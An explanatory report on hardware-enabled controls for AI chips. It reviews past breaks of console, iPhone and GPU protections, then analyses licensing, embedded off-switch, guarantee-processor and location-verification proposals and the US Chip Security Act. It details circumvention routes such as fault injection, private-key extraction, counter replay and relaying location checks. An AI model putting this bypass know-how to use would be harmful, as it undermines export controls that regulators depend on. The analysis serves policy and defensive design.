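Microsoft's engineers had studied their earlier failures. Pure Xbox (2026) mentions a 2019 presentation in which one of them, Tony Chen, compared the console's security with that of previous models. But there was probably also less demand for a way to break it. From 2016, owners could pay about $19 to register as developers and run their own programs on an ordinary Xbox One, and many of its games were also available for PCs. It's hard to say how much of the twelve years was due to the design and how much to lower demand. Either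 way, the attack appeared several years after the console went out of production.

### The iPhone's Secure Enclave

Apple introduced the Secure Enclave with the iPhone 5S in 2013. *Demystifying the Secure Enclave Processor*, by Mandt, Solnik and Wang, describes it as a separate security circuit for data such as fingerprints and cryptographic keys. It runs its own small operating system. Apple has since used a version of the same core software to protect camera and microphone data from the main operating system, according to Help Net Security's *Apple details Secure Exclaves, isolated runtimes for camera and microphone data* (2026).

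The enclave mixes the owner's passcode with a key that is different in every phone and that software can't read. A thief who copies the phone's storage to a faster computer therefore gains nothing, because only that phone can test a guess. Apple makes each guess take about 80 milliseconds. Trying all million six-digit passcodes at that rate would take

1,000,000 × 0.08 = 80,000 seconds,

or about 22 hours. The enclave prevents this by imposing growing delays after wrong guesses. Someone who defeats the delays still has to guess, and six random lower-case letters and digits would take up to five and a half years.

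In 2019 a researcher released checkm8, an attack on the permanent start-up code of the main processor in iPhones from the 4S to the X. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of security flaws, noted that the attack required physical access and did not survive a restart. The enclave's data stayed protected from anyone without the passcode or fingerprint. Apple had planned for such an attack. Trail of Bits' *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019) explains that if someone switches the phone into a less secure debugging state, the enclave changes the key it mixes with the passcode, so the user's data can no longer be decrypted.

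The enclave's own start-up code also had a flaw. In August 2020, 9to5Mac reported that Pangu, a Chinese hacking team, had found it, that Apple could not patch it, and that it affected chips from the A7 to the A11. The iPhone Wiki's *blackbird Exploit* lists only the A8, A9, A10 and the T2 security chip used in Macs, and says the attack must be combined with one on the main processor's start-up. checkm8 provided that second attack on the same generations of phone. ITPro's *Apple's T2 security chip has an "unpatchable" vulnerability* reports that researchers combined the two against Macs.

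The first public break therefore came about seven years after the enclave's launch, but private ones may have come earlier. By 2018 the US company Grayshift was selling police a device that reportedly guessed iPhone passcodes. Attackers have different incentives on iPhones than on consoles. People who want to run their own software on an iPhone need to control the main processor, and the enclave mostly doesn't stop them. The people who need to break the enclave include thieves and companies that unlock phones for the police, and they have good reasons to keep a working attack secret.

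Apple's next two generations of chip lasted longer. In June 2026 the security company Paradigm Shift published usbliter8, an attack on the permanent start-up code of the A12 and A13 chips, introduced in 2018 and 2019. MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* (2026) says the cause appears to be a bug in the chips' USB hardware, and that the A14 and later chips aren't affected. According to TechSpot, an attacker needs the phone and a Raspberry Pi, a cheap small computer. The attack doesn't break the enclave, but its discoverers warned that it opens more ways to attack the enclave. Paradigm Shift's *Introducing usbliter8* (2026) says the most effective remedy is to buy newer hardware.

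Software flaws are much easier to repair. iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* (2026) reports that on 16 October 2026 the company Calif demonstrated removing Apple's restrictions from an iPhone 18 Pro, despite a new hardware defence against memory errors. Apple fixed most of the flaws ten days later. Calif had previously said that Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview helped it build an attack on the same defence in a Mac chip in under a week. If AI makes flaws easier to find, code that nobody can update becomes a bigger risk.

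### Nvidia's mining limiter

The consoles and phones restricted which software could run. In February 2021, Nvidia instead restricted how fast a graphics card could do one task. It announced that its new RTX 3060 would mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, at about half the card's normal speed. Miners were buying graphics cards, and gamers faced a shortage. Nvidia also announced a separate range of products for miners that day, so it also had a commercial reason to keep the two markets apart.

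Nvidia said the RTX 3060's driver looked for specific attributes of Ethereum mining. The mining calculation has a recognisable pattern. For each attempt, the card reads 8,192 bytes, in 64 blocks of 128 bytes from unpredictable places in a file of several gigabytes. The RTX 3060 could read 360 billion bytes a second, so it could make at most about 44 million attempts a second, however fast its processor was.

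Bryan Del Rizzo, an Nvidia spokesman, said a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware would prevent anyone from removing the limit. In mid-March, less than three weeks after the card went on sale, Nvidia itself released a test driver that removed the limit in some configurations. It said it had accidentally included code meant for internal development.

Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it, and the cards kept accepting it because its signature was genuine. The handshake worked as designed, since a signature identifies who released a piece of software but not whether they meant to release it. Nvidia had to ship a revised card that the leaked driver could not unlock, and in May it extended the limiter to several other models.

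Miners then tried to defeat the limiter directly. By August 2021, a mining program called NBMiner could reach about 70 per cent of full speed on the newer limited cards. In May 2022, NiceHash, a marketplace for mining, released software that restored full speed on most of them. Each miner only had to download a program, so bypassing the limiter cost almost nothing per card.

The full bypass came about fourteen months after the card's launch. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, so the limiter reduced miners' income for much of the time it mattered. But graphics cards remained scarce and expensive throughout 2021. The limit also covered only certain calculations, and miners could switch to other cryptocurrencies. A control that slows only some AI workloads would also have to recognise them, and users could rewrite their programs to look different.

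### Stolen certificates

In February 2022, a few months before NiceHash's release, a group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's computers. It claimed to have taken about a terabyte of data and threatened to publish it. Among other things, it demanded that Nvidia remove the mining limiter. The group also offered a bypass for sale but never proved that it had one. No public evidence links the theft to NiceHash's method.

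The stolen data included two certificates that Nvidia had used to sign Windows drivers, along with their private keys. Both had expired years before, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them because Microsoft had exempted older certificates to keep old hardware working. Within days, criminals were using the stolen certificates to make malicious programs look like Nvidia software. Microsoft could block the certificates, but a general block would also have affected genuine old drivers.

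The stolen keys could sign software for Windows but not firmware for Nvidia's chips. Nobody has shown publicly that the thieves also obtained the firmware keys. With those, they could have written firmware that every chip of the affected types would accept, without physical access to any of them. As when Sony lost its key through a mathematical error, the weak point was the company that did the signing.

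### Paying to unlock a processor

Intel has sold processors with locked features that customers could pay to unlock. In 2010 it offered a $50 upgrade card for one of its cheap desktop processors, the Pentium G6951. The buyer typed in a code to unlock circuits already in the chip, which gave it a larger cache (fast memory inside the chip) and let it run more tasks at once.

Intel On Demand applied the same idea to server processors from January 2023. Buyers could pay to activate circuits that speed up tasks such as encryption, compression and moving data, or to enlarge the protected memory areas used for confidential computing. Intel issued each licence for a particular processor. The server's software wrote the licence into the processor's permanent memory, and the processor checked it against a certificate already stored there. If the check succeeded, the processor activated the feature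 after a restart.

Unlike a dongle's check, Intel On Demand's licence check runs in the same chip as the feature it protects, and a licence for one processor doesn't work in another. No break has been made public, but this is only weak evidence that the check is strong, because the buyers were mostly companies that depended on Intel for support and future supplies, and most of the locked features were specialised. A company would also have little reason to attack its own servers when it could pay for the feature, an option that a company under an export ban doesn't have. Intel On Demand does show that a chip maker can put licence checks into a mass-produced data-centre processor and sell it to ordinary customers, which is relevant to the proposals for licensing AI chips.

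### Where each control failed

| Control | Where the failure lay | First public break | Class break? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox (2001) | Design, with a shared key on an open connection; later, software | About four months | Yes |
| PlayStation 3 (2006) | Software, then Sony's signing key | About four years | Yes |
| Xbox One (2013) | Physical attack on permanent code | About twelve years | No for unlocking consoles, but it exposes software they share |
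| Secure Enclave (2013) | Flaw in permanent code, reached through a flaw in the main processor | About seven years | Partly; it covers whole chip generations, but the attacker needs each phone and its passcode |
| Nvidia mining limiter (2021) | Nvidia's own release, then software | Under three weeks; full bypass after about fourteen months | Yes |
| Intel On Demand (2023) | No public break | None | Not applicable |

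The periods in the table are only a rough measure of strength, because they also depend on how many people were trying and whether they published. Still, the three clear class breaks came from mistakes that a maker can avoid without tamper-resistant packaging. Microsoft could have checked a signature inside the processor instead of sending a shared key across the board. Sony could have used a different random number for each signature, and Nvidia could have better controlled what it released.

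Once a maker has avoided such mistakes, an attacker may have to work on the chip itself, as Gaasedelen did. An attack like his would be slow to repeat on thousands of chips, but odds of one in 10,000 per attempt are good enough for someone who needs only one copy of a model's weights and can restart a machine all night.

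## Licences, meters and off-switches for AI chips, 2023 to 2026

Policy researchers turned to controls built into the chip because export rules are hard to enforce once a chip is abroad. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) argues that the US rules on Nvidia's H200 chips in China will work only as well as somebody can audit the chips and their users there, where the United States has little leverage. A control inside the chip goes wherever the chip goes. It would also affect few other products, since high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced as of 2023, according to O'Gara and colleagues. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, pointed out that iPhones already use hardware controls to keep out unauthorised apps, and that Google uses them to check the chips in its data centres remotely.

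### A licence for a number of clock cycles

Two reports in 2024, one led by Onni Aarne and the other by Gabriel Kulp of the research organisation RAND, proposed that an AI chip should run only while it has a valid digital licence. This is called offline licensing, because the chip needs no internet connection. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, then worked out the simplest version he could, for a regulator who only wants to switch chips on or off:

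1. The owner sends the chip's ID number to the regulator, by email if necessary. If the regulator approves, it signs a small file and sends it back.
2. When the chip starts, secure boot checks its firmware. The firmware then looks for a licence and checks the signature, the chip's ID number and the licence's own serial number.
3. If everything is in order, the chip permanently records the serial number and adds the licence's allowance to a meter.
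4. The meter counts down while the chip runs. At zero the chip stops and looks for another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use these up in about 588,000 seconds, just under a week. Someone who stole the chip while it was running could use it for the rest of that week, plus any time allowed by the owner's stored licences.

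Each part of the licence stops a different cheat:

| Part of the licence | Cheat it stops | What the chip needs |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Writing your own licence | The regulator's public key, where the holder cannot change it |
| Device ID | Using one licence on thousands of chips | An ID that the holder cannot change |
| Serial number | Using one licence repeatedly on the same chip | A permanent record of the highest number used so far |
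| Allowance | Running indefinitely on one licence | An honest meter, and a way to stop or slow the chip |

Petrie's licence has no expiry date, which would require a clock that the holder can't set back. An owner could therefore save up licences and keep running the chip after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that the regulator could require each chip to attest that it has used its old licences before sending it more. Switching the chip off cancels the rest of the current licence, which inconveniences honest owners. Saving the remainder would require memory that the chip can rewrite but the holder can't.

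Instead of clock cycles, a meter could measure energy, arithmetic operations, or the data moving to memory or between chips, all of which Kulp's report considered. A regulator who cared only about large training runs could meter the traffic between chips without affecting people who use a single chip. Petrie chose clock cycles because they are close to running time and every chip can count them. His firmware, unlike Nvidia's mining limiter, also doesn't have to recognise what the chip is computing.

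When the allowance runs out, the chip can stop completely or slow down. Slowing down is less disruptive if a licence arrives late, but it leaves the owner of a large cluster with useful computing power. If 100,000 chips each fell to 1 per cent of full speed, together they could still do the work of 1,000 chips at full speed.

Some products already slow down without a licence. Nvidia sells software that divides one data-centre GPU into several virtual ones. Nvidia's *About GRID Licensing Reference* says that an unlicensed virtual GPU eventually drops to three frames a second and loses CUDA, which programs use to run general calculations on Nvidia chips. But Nvidia enforces these licences in software, or sometimes only through the customer's contract. Intel On Demand is a closer precedent for hardware-enabled controls because its check runs inside the processor.

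### What has to hold on the workbench

Someone who has the chip and the tools to tamper with it would attack the regulator's public key, the record of used licences, the meter or the mechanism that stops the chip, because forging a well-made digital signature is unlikely to work.

In Petrie's design the public key is part of the firmware, so the chip's holder can't replace it without forging the manufacturer's signature. This makes the manufacturer's signing key as valuable to an attacker as the regulator's. Petrie suggests that each licence could require signatures from several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group, but that wouldn't help if an attacker could sign firmware that ignored licences.

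Genuine firmware can have flaws too. The chip records the oldest version it will accept and can only raise that limit, so an owner can't go back to firmware from before licensing. But the chip will run any signed version the limit allows. One flawed release is enough to unlock every chip whose limit hasn't moved past it, much as Nvidia's accidental test driver unlocked the mining limiter in 2021.

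The record of used licences also has to move in only one direction. Chips contain fuses that they can blow but not restore, so a count stored in fuses can only go up. Petrie guesses that an existing chip might have tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each licence uses one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses and a five-year life needs licences that last at least

1,825 / 100 ≈ 18 days,

and longer if the chip restarts often, because each restart uses up another licence. Longer licences save fuses but give a thief more time. If the chip has no secure memory to spare, it could generate a request containing random data at each start and run only after the regulator had signed it. Old licences would then be useless, but the owner would have to contact the regulator after every restart.

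The meter relies on signals that a holder might block or slow down. Petrie suggests comparing several readings, for example from the chip's different clocks. If they disagree, the chip should cancel the remaining allowance. Without a penalty like this, an attacker could experiment without consequence.

Petrie says the least about how to stop the chip. He recommends tying the meter check to an operation the chip performs constantly, but how hard it would be to disable the stop depends on details that manufacturers don't publish. Fault injection is an obvious concern because it defeated the Xbox One's start-up code.

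### How one-way counters failed in PCs

Ordinary PCs also need a one-way counter. A PC's security processor counts wrong PIN entries, and many PCs store this count, encrypted, in a separate flash memory chip on the circuit board. An attacker who can't read the count may still be able to save a copy and restore it later, which erases the wrong guesses made in between. Some newer flash chips therefore include a replay-protected counter, which lets the processor detect an old copy.

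*Hello Again* (Werling, Prein and colleagues, November 2026) was the first practical security analysis of these counters. Restoring an old copy failed on every PC the researchers tested that used the counters. However, two assumptions behind the protection were wrong. One leading manufacturer's flash chips could leak the secret key that authenticates the counter, and one processor maker's controller didn't confirm that the counter had advanced. Either flaw let the researchers reset the count of wrong guesses, using cheap hardware connected inside the PC.

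Windows normally slows an attacker to one guess every ten minutes, so trying all 10,000 four-digit PINs takes 69 days, but the researchers needed at most 40 hours. For a six-digit PIN protecting an encrypted disk, the maximum fell from 19 years to 20 days. None of the affected companies committed to fixing the underlying flaws, although Microsoft raised its recommended minimum PIN length to six digits.

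The study tested PCs, and its attacks don't apply to a count stored in fuses inside an AI chip. They are relevant if the count is stored in a separate component, because whoever holds the hardware can reach the wires between that component and the chip. According to Nvidia's description of the H100, which Petrie quotes, a security device checks the GPU's firmware before letting the GPU start. If that device is a separate chip, and if it were also used to store the licence record, its messages to the GPU would need better protection than the tested PCs had.

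Someone unlocking AI chips would have to add hardware to each one, whereas a PIN thief usually wants to open only one laptop. The extra work may not be much of an obstacle, since at $100 a chip, modifying 10,000 chips would cost $1 million, a small fraction of the price of the chips.

### Starting with firmware

Petrie chose firmware mainly because it could be introduced quickly. According to Nvidia, the H100 already has secure boot and protection against reverting to old firmware, so it appears to have the features his design needs, though he couldn't tell how much secure memory was free. A firmware update could also add licensing to chips already in use. Owners of smuggled chips would have little reason to install it, but Petrie suggests making it a condition of the warranty or of permission to buy more chips.

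A regulator could also use the performance counters in GPUs as meters. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers this the cheapest approach and the weakest against a determined opponent, because the counters were designed for debugging and firmware can access them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) accepts that firmware controls won't be perfectly secure and aims only to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work. That goal seems about right for controls that many chip holders would never try to break, but it isn't enough against a well-funded laboratory.

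### Ten thousand locks on one chip

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, acknowledged that a sophisticated attacker could target a single point of failure in a firmware design. He proposed spreading the decision whether the chip may run across thousands of small circuits, called security blocks. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data, and disables it without a recent licence. Defeating one block gains an attacker almost nothing, because the others still keep the chip from working.

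When the power comes on, each block has an allowance of zero. It generates a random 128-bit number, which the owner sends to whoever authorises the chip's use. The authoriser signs a licence for that number. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance, which then falls by one with each operation. A chip that stops receiving licences therefore turns itself off. Petrie chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a smuggled chip in a shielded room.

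The random number does the job of the serial number in the firmware design, because an old licence works only if the same number comes up again. Suppose a million chips with 10,000 blocks each receive two licences per block every day for five years. That comes to 10⁶ × 10⁴ × 2 × 1,825 = 3.65 × 10¹³ licences. The chance that a new number matches any of them is about

3.65 × 10¹³ / 2¹²⁸ ≈ 10⁻²⁵.

The public key is built into the circuit, so the holder can't replace it by changing the firmware. The main type of block also contains no secret key to extract.

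Petrie estimated the size of a block from a published circuit for ECDSA, the signature scheme that Sony misused, which has fewer than 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is 36,000 transistors, which he rounds up to 40,000. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up

10,000 × 40,000 / 80,000,000,000 = 0.005,

or 0.5 per cent of the chip, assuming they are packed as densely as the rest.

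The total is small, but each block has little room to spare. The signature circuit leaves only about 4,000 transistors for the random number generator, the allowance counter, the essential operation and any defences. Petrie recommends duplicate counters, random timing and fault detectors. A block that stored a secret key would also need protection from side-channel attacks. If these defences made each block ten times larger, 10,000 blocks would take up 5 per cent of the chip, so a designer might reasonably prefer fewer, better-defended blocks.

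Petrie lists the attacks he expects and his reply to each:

| Attack | Petrie's reply |
|---|---|
| Reusing a licence | A new random number each time, or a counter in permanent memory |
| Using only parts of the chip without blocks | Audit the layout so that every path goes through several blocks |
| Voltage or laser faults | Thousands of separate targets, random timing, and detectors that cancel the allowance |
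| Editing the circuit | Features too small for most ion-beam machines, thousands of edits per chip, and security circuits right beside essential ones |
| Extracting secrets | Store only a public key, or give each block its own secret |
| A back door added during design or manufacture | Audit the design and take apart a sample of finished chips |
| Breaking the signature scheme | Use several schemes, including some that resist quantum computers, and some blocks without cryptography |
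| Stealing the authoriser's keys | Require several parties to sign, and use different keys for different batches |
| Destroying the authoriser's keys | Keep backups in several places |
| Cutting off communications | Issue licences that last for days, and plan other ways to deliver them |

His design works best against attacks that someone has to repeat on every block. If an attacker could defeat each block 99 per cent of the time, the chance of defeating all 10,000 would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

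Editing the circuits would also be very slow, and a mistake could ruin the chip. Petrie mainly considers a secret project with a billion dollars, and he wants to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. Such a project could spend up to $100,000 per chip. Anderson quotes $100 an hour for an ion-beam machine, so this would buy 1,000 hours per chip, or six minutes for each of 10,000 blocks on the chip.

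Both calculations assume that the attacker must defeat each block separately. A mistake in the blocks' shared design could be a class break, where one attack works on all of them, so Petrie wants several different designs on each chip. The attacker might also not need to unlock every block. Manufacturers routinely sell GPUs with a few faulty processing units turned off, so a partly unlocked chip could still be useful. Ansari adds that the blocks are physically exposed across the chip, with no single protective boundary around them.

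One of Petrie's alternative blocks uses no cryptography. The block and the authoriser share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must supply 50 that the block picks at random. After 100 licences, someone who had recorded every licence would know at most half the bits. Petrie calculates that about 25 of the next 50 would be unknown, so finding them would take about 2²⁵ guesses, or a year at one guess a second.

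That estimate seems too optimistic. If every wrong answer brings a new request, the attacker will sometimes get one for which they already know most of the bits. They have a 50% chance of knowing each requested bit and otherwise must guess between 0 and 1, so the chance of a completely correct answer is (3/4)⁵⁰, or about one in 1.8 million. At one guess a second, the attacker would succeed in about three weeks on average. To prevent this, the block would have to repeat the same request until it got the right answer, even after a restart.

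Honest owners would also face problems. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing during the chip's life, about one chip in a hundred would lose at least one block. The blocks also have to send their random numbers out of the data centre. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes per chip, but 10,000 numbers of 16 bytes each come to 160 kilobytes. He expects this transfer to worry owners who keep their data centres disconnected from the internet. Their concern is reasonable, because a compromised chip could send out encrypted secrets instead, and these would look exactly like random numbers.

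### A guarantee processor beside the accelerator

A licence controls whether a chip runs, but governments may also want to restrict what it runs. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, for this purpose. The design would place a second chip, called the guarantee processor, between the accelerator and everything outside it. The guarantee processor can inspect, encrypt or block the data and instructions going in and out. An interlock prevents the accelerator from executing any instruction that the guarantee processor hasn't approved. A protective enclosure holds both chips and the accelerator's memory.

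The guarantee processor could, for example, limit the size of a training run. Each one would attach a signed receipt to its intermediate results, stating how much computation produced them. Suppose two accelerators start from the same result, which took 4 units of computation, and each does 1 more unit of work. Each receipt shows 5 units, but the total is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, because the shared 4 units count only once. The receipts must therefore record where each result came from. If the limit were 5.5 units, each accelerator could finish its own work, but the guarantee processors would block them from combining the results.

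The designers wanted rival governments to be able to trust the same chips. The guarantee processor's design would be open source, and new rules would need signatures from an agreed number of parties. A chip might have to install an update every three months or stop working. To prevent governments from using updates to impose ever stricter rules, the designers suggested letting owners return permanently to a basic set of rules, perhaps just a limit on how many chips can work together. A later report in the series, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), says it would be very useful if developers could make credible promises about their work without revealing how they build their models.

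Petrie and colleagues preferred a separate guarantee processor because outsiders could inspect it more easily than a circuit inside a closed-source accelerator, and because manufacturers could reuse it with different accelerators. But someone could intercept the accelerators before assembly and use them without the guarantee processor. Pairing the two chips cryptographically would help prevent this if the accelerator worked only with its paired processor.

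Ansari identifies two further weaknesses. Concentrating enforcement in one processor makes it easier to protect physically but creates a single point of failure. Nobody has published an estimate of how much performance the accelerator would lose if all its data had to pass through another chip, either. The loss could be substantial, because an H100 can exchange up to 900 gigabytes a second with other GPUs. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was technically feasible, but they didn't know whether it could be secure enough without raising the price or reducing performance too much.

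### What exists and how long the rest would take

| | Firmware licensing | Embedded off-switch | FlexHEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| What enforces the rule | The accelerator's firmware | Thousands of circuits in the accelerator | A separate guarantee processor |
| Main advantage | Speed, and it can reach chips already sold | An attacker must defeat many circuits | Can enforce detailed rules that change over time |
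| Main weakness | Single points of failure | A flaw shared by all the blocks | One processor to defeat, and unknown performance costs |
| State of the design | On paper, using existing security features | On paper | A basic proof of concept was under way in 2024 |
| Published lead time | Three months for a proof of concept, six for a robust version, a year to deploy | Two to four years, by Petrie's 2024 estimate for hardware licensing in general | A target of two to four years for manufacture at scale |

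Petrie's estimate for firmware is rough, because he had no access to the chips' internal designs. The FlexHEG team was building its proof of concept from ordinary components for less than $5,000 a unit, but didn't intend it to meet all the security requirements. The project's *Memo* (2024) expressed hope for compelling prototypes by the end of 2025, given a coordinated research effort. In April 2026 Ansari still classed on-chip metering, including both new hardware designs, as needing research and development, and cited Barnett and colleagues, who found no functional prototypes.

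Ansari also repeats an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for them to become widespread enough, for a total of five and a half to eight years. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) says countries could verify AI activity in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, partly by installing special-purpose hardware there. That hardware would be easier to build because it would only have to report on a data centre, not shut down every chip in it.

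Chips with controls could soon provide most of the computing power once production began. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had a control, chips without one would provide half of the total after ten months and less than 4 per cent after four years. But most of the older chips would still work and could train any model they could train before. Of the three designs, firmware licensing offers the easiest way to control these older chips, provided their owners install the update.

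## Proving where a chip is: location checks and US law, 2025 to 2026

A location check requires much less of an AI chip than a licence does, because the chip only has to answer an occasional message and keeps running whatever the answer reveals. Partly for that reason, location checks have come closer than licences or off-switches to becoming US law.

Supporters want them mainly to expose smuggling. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes the usual method. A shell company imports chips legally into Malaysia or another third country, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs US export controls, has no reliable way to know where chips go after the first export.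 That is the view of Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

### Turning delay into distance

GPS works badly for this purpose, because its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to imitate. Most proposals rely instead on how long a message takes to reach the chip and come back:

1. A server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number.
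2. The chip signs the number with a private key that no other chip has, and returns it.
3. The server checks the signature and notes how long the exchange took.

If the round trip takes time t and signals travel at speed v, the chip can be no further away than

d = vt / 2.

Light covers about 300,000 km a second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 300,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,500 km away, however the message travelled. Light travels at about two-thirds of that speed in optical fibre, so the limit falls to 1,000 km if the message went by fibre all the way.

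The holder can't prepare an answer in advance, because the number is random. A relay in the permitted country doesn't help either, since it would have to forward the number to the real chip and wait for the signature. The holder can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip look further away. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators assume a chip is in a forbidden location if the measurements can't rule it out. A compliant data centre with a slow connection might then come under suspicion.

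Suppose a company in Johor, in southern Malaysia, says it still has its chips, and a server in nearby Singapore checks them. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore. A round trip takes at least 13 milliseconds at the speed of light and about 20 in fibre, so a reply within 13 milliseconds proves that whatever signed it was closer than Hainan. The measured time also includes signing, and each millisecond of that adds 150 km to the maximum distance the server calculates. The server could subtract a known signing time, but a holder who made the chip sign faster could then keep it somewhat farther away than the server calculates.

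Location is harder to verify near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so the whole exchange with a server there would have to finish in under a millisecond for the speed of light alone to rule out China. O'Gara and colleagues think satellite services with authenticated signals might suit such cases, although the owner would have to install an antenna.

Using several servers can narrow down the location. Suppose two servers are 2,000 km apart and each gets a reply in 12 milliseconds. At fibre speed, the chip is within 1,200 km of both, so it must be where circles of that radius around the servers overlap, an area 400 km wide and about 1,330 km long. If the holder might have a faster link, the chip could be up to 1,800 km from each server, and the overlap grows to about 1,600 by 3,000 km. A third server off to one side would rule out much of that area.

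Location checks don't require expensive equipment. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* found that software alone could probably verify where chips are, for less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer reports a much higher IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. A demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips used Google's existing cloud servers instead. Even the highest estimate is small compared with the trade the checks would monitor. AI Frontiers cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. The highest annual estimate is about 4% of the value of those chips.

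### Fast routes, bad clocks and copied keys

Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path, so regulators would probably calibrate their distance estimates with ordinary connections. They might find that each millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to 60 km, not the 100 km that straight fibre allows. A chip holder with a private line could then make a chip seem closer than it is. A chip 1,000 km away on a straight fibre would reply in 10 milliseconds, and the regulator would estimate its distance at 600 km. The light-speed limit of 1,500 km would still be correct, but the area within it might include a forbidden country. O'Gara and colleagues recommend taking many measurements from many servers, which makes it difficult to fake one location consistently.

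An attacker could also break into a landmark and change its clock, or flood it with traffic so that it can't check any chips. O'Gara and colleagues cite a protocol that stays reliable even if a certain share of the landmarks are compromised. The regulator at least controls these servers and can guard them, replace them and compare their results.

An attacker who has physical possession of the chip may be able to extract its private key. If they load that key into an ordinary computer in Malaysia, the computer can answer every challenge on time while the chip is used in China. The server still measures the delay correctly, but it is measuring the delay to the computer instead of the chip. A location check is therefore only as strong as the chip's protection against key extraction, and researchers have already extracted attestation keys from server processors.

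Checking for duplicate identities can expose cloned devices, but it wouldn't catch this attack because the smuggled chip never has to contact a landmark. One computer could also answer location checks for thousands of chips once the attacker had extracted each chip's key. If extraction cost $10,000 a chip, it would add just over a quarter to the $37,500 price, which would discourage some buyers but probably not all.

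### What happens after a failed check

A smuggler can avoid that expense by letting the check fail. A chip that stops responding to location checks works as well as before, and BIS learns only that it is missing. If BIS learned this while the shell company still existed, it could question the company and block its next order, but the chips already delivered would stay in use.

Location checks also don't show who is using a chip. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats verifying location, user and purpose as separate problems. Some Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, where every chip would pass a location check. According to a Reuters article in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the Commerce Department authority over that practice.

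### The bill of May 2025

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, originally wanted to require a location check on chips and block them from starting without the proper export licence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Two unnamed sources said that Alphabet, Google's parent company, already tracked its own AI chips in a similar way to protect them from theft.

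Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* on 8 May 2025, and a House version followed a week later with Foster as a sponsor. The bill included the location check but did not require chips to refuse to start. The Commerce Department would have to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export within 180 days of the bill becoming law, using techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" at the time.

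The bill would require licensed exporters to promptly report any credible information that someone had tampered with a chip or tried to, including efforts to "disable, spoof, manipulate, mislead or circumvent" the location check. This is a form of tamper evidence, but it depends on the exporter finding out about the tampering, and a holder who quietly extracted a key might leave no sign of it.

The Commerce Department would also have a year to study further protections, including ways to prevent tampering and to change how illicitly acquired chips function. The study would have to estimate the cost of defeating each method at scale, which is sensible because so much depends on the cost per chip. Within two years of finishing the study, the department could require further mechanisms, which could include off-switches.

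### Back doors and the Clipper chip

That summer, China's cybersecurity regulator asked Nvidia whether its chips contained back doors, hidden ways for outsiders to get into a system. Transformer suggests that the bill had added to Chinese concerns. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or kill switches. In August its chief security officer wrote that building them in would be "a gift to hackers", according to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), which repeats a report by the news site Semafor.

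The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a Washington group, compared the bill with the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in the 1990s for encrypting telephone calls. Clipper gave officials a built-in way to decrypt the calls. A researcher at AT&T found a major flaw in it in 1994, and only one commercial phone ever used it. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for AI safety laws, replied that a location check is fundamentally different because companies would hold the location data and would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

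The comparison with Clipper seems weak for the location check, since a signed random number reveals nothing about the customer's data. The comparison is more convincing for the proposed study of ways to change how smuggled chips function, because a mechanism that can disable a smuggled chip could also disable a legitimate customer's. The CAIS Action Fund was optimistic about precision when it described verifying that a chip stays within 50 miles. At fibre speed, that distance allows only 0.8 milliseconds for the whole exchange, so the server would have to be close by.

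In July, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members include Nvidia, and other trade groups asked the House for a full feasibility review before any legislation. Former congressional staff told Semafor that Nvidia had privately gone further, saying that locating chips would require entirely new technology and that the tracking would still be easy to spoof. But according to the Argentine news site Infobae, Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had assured him they could locate chips, though never in writing. Nvidia did not confirm his account.

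### Nvidia's own location software

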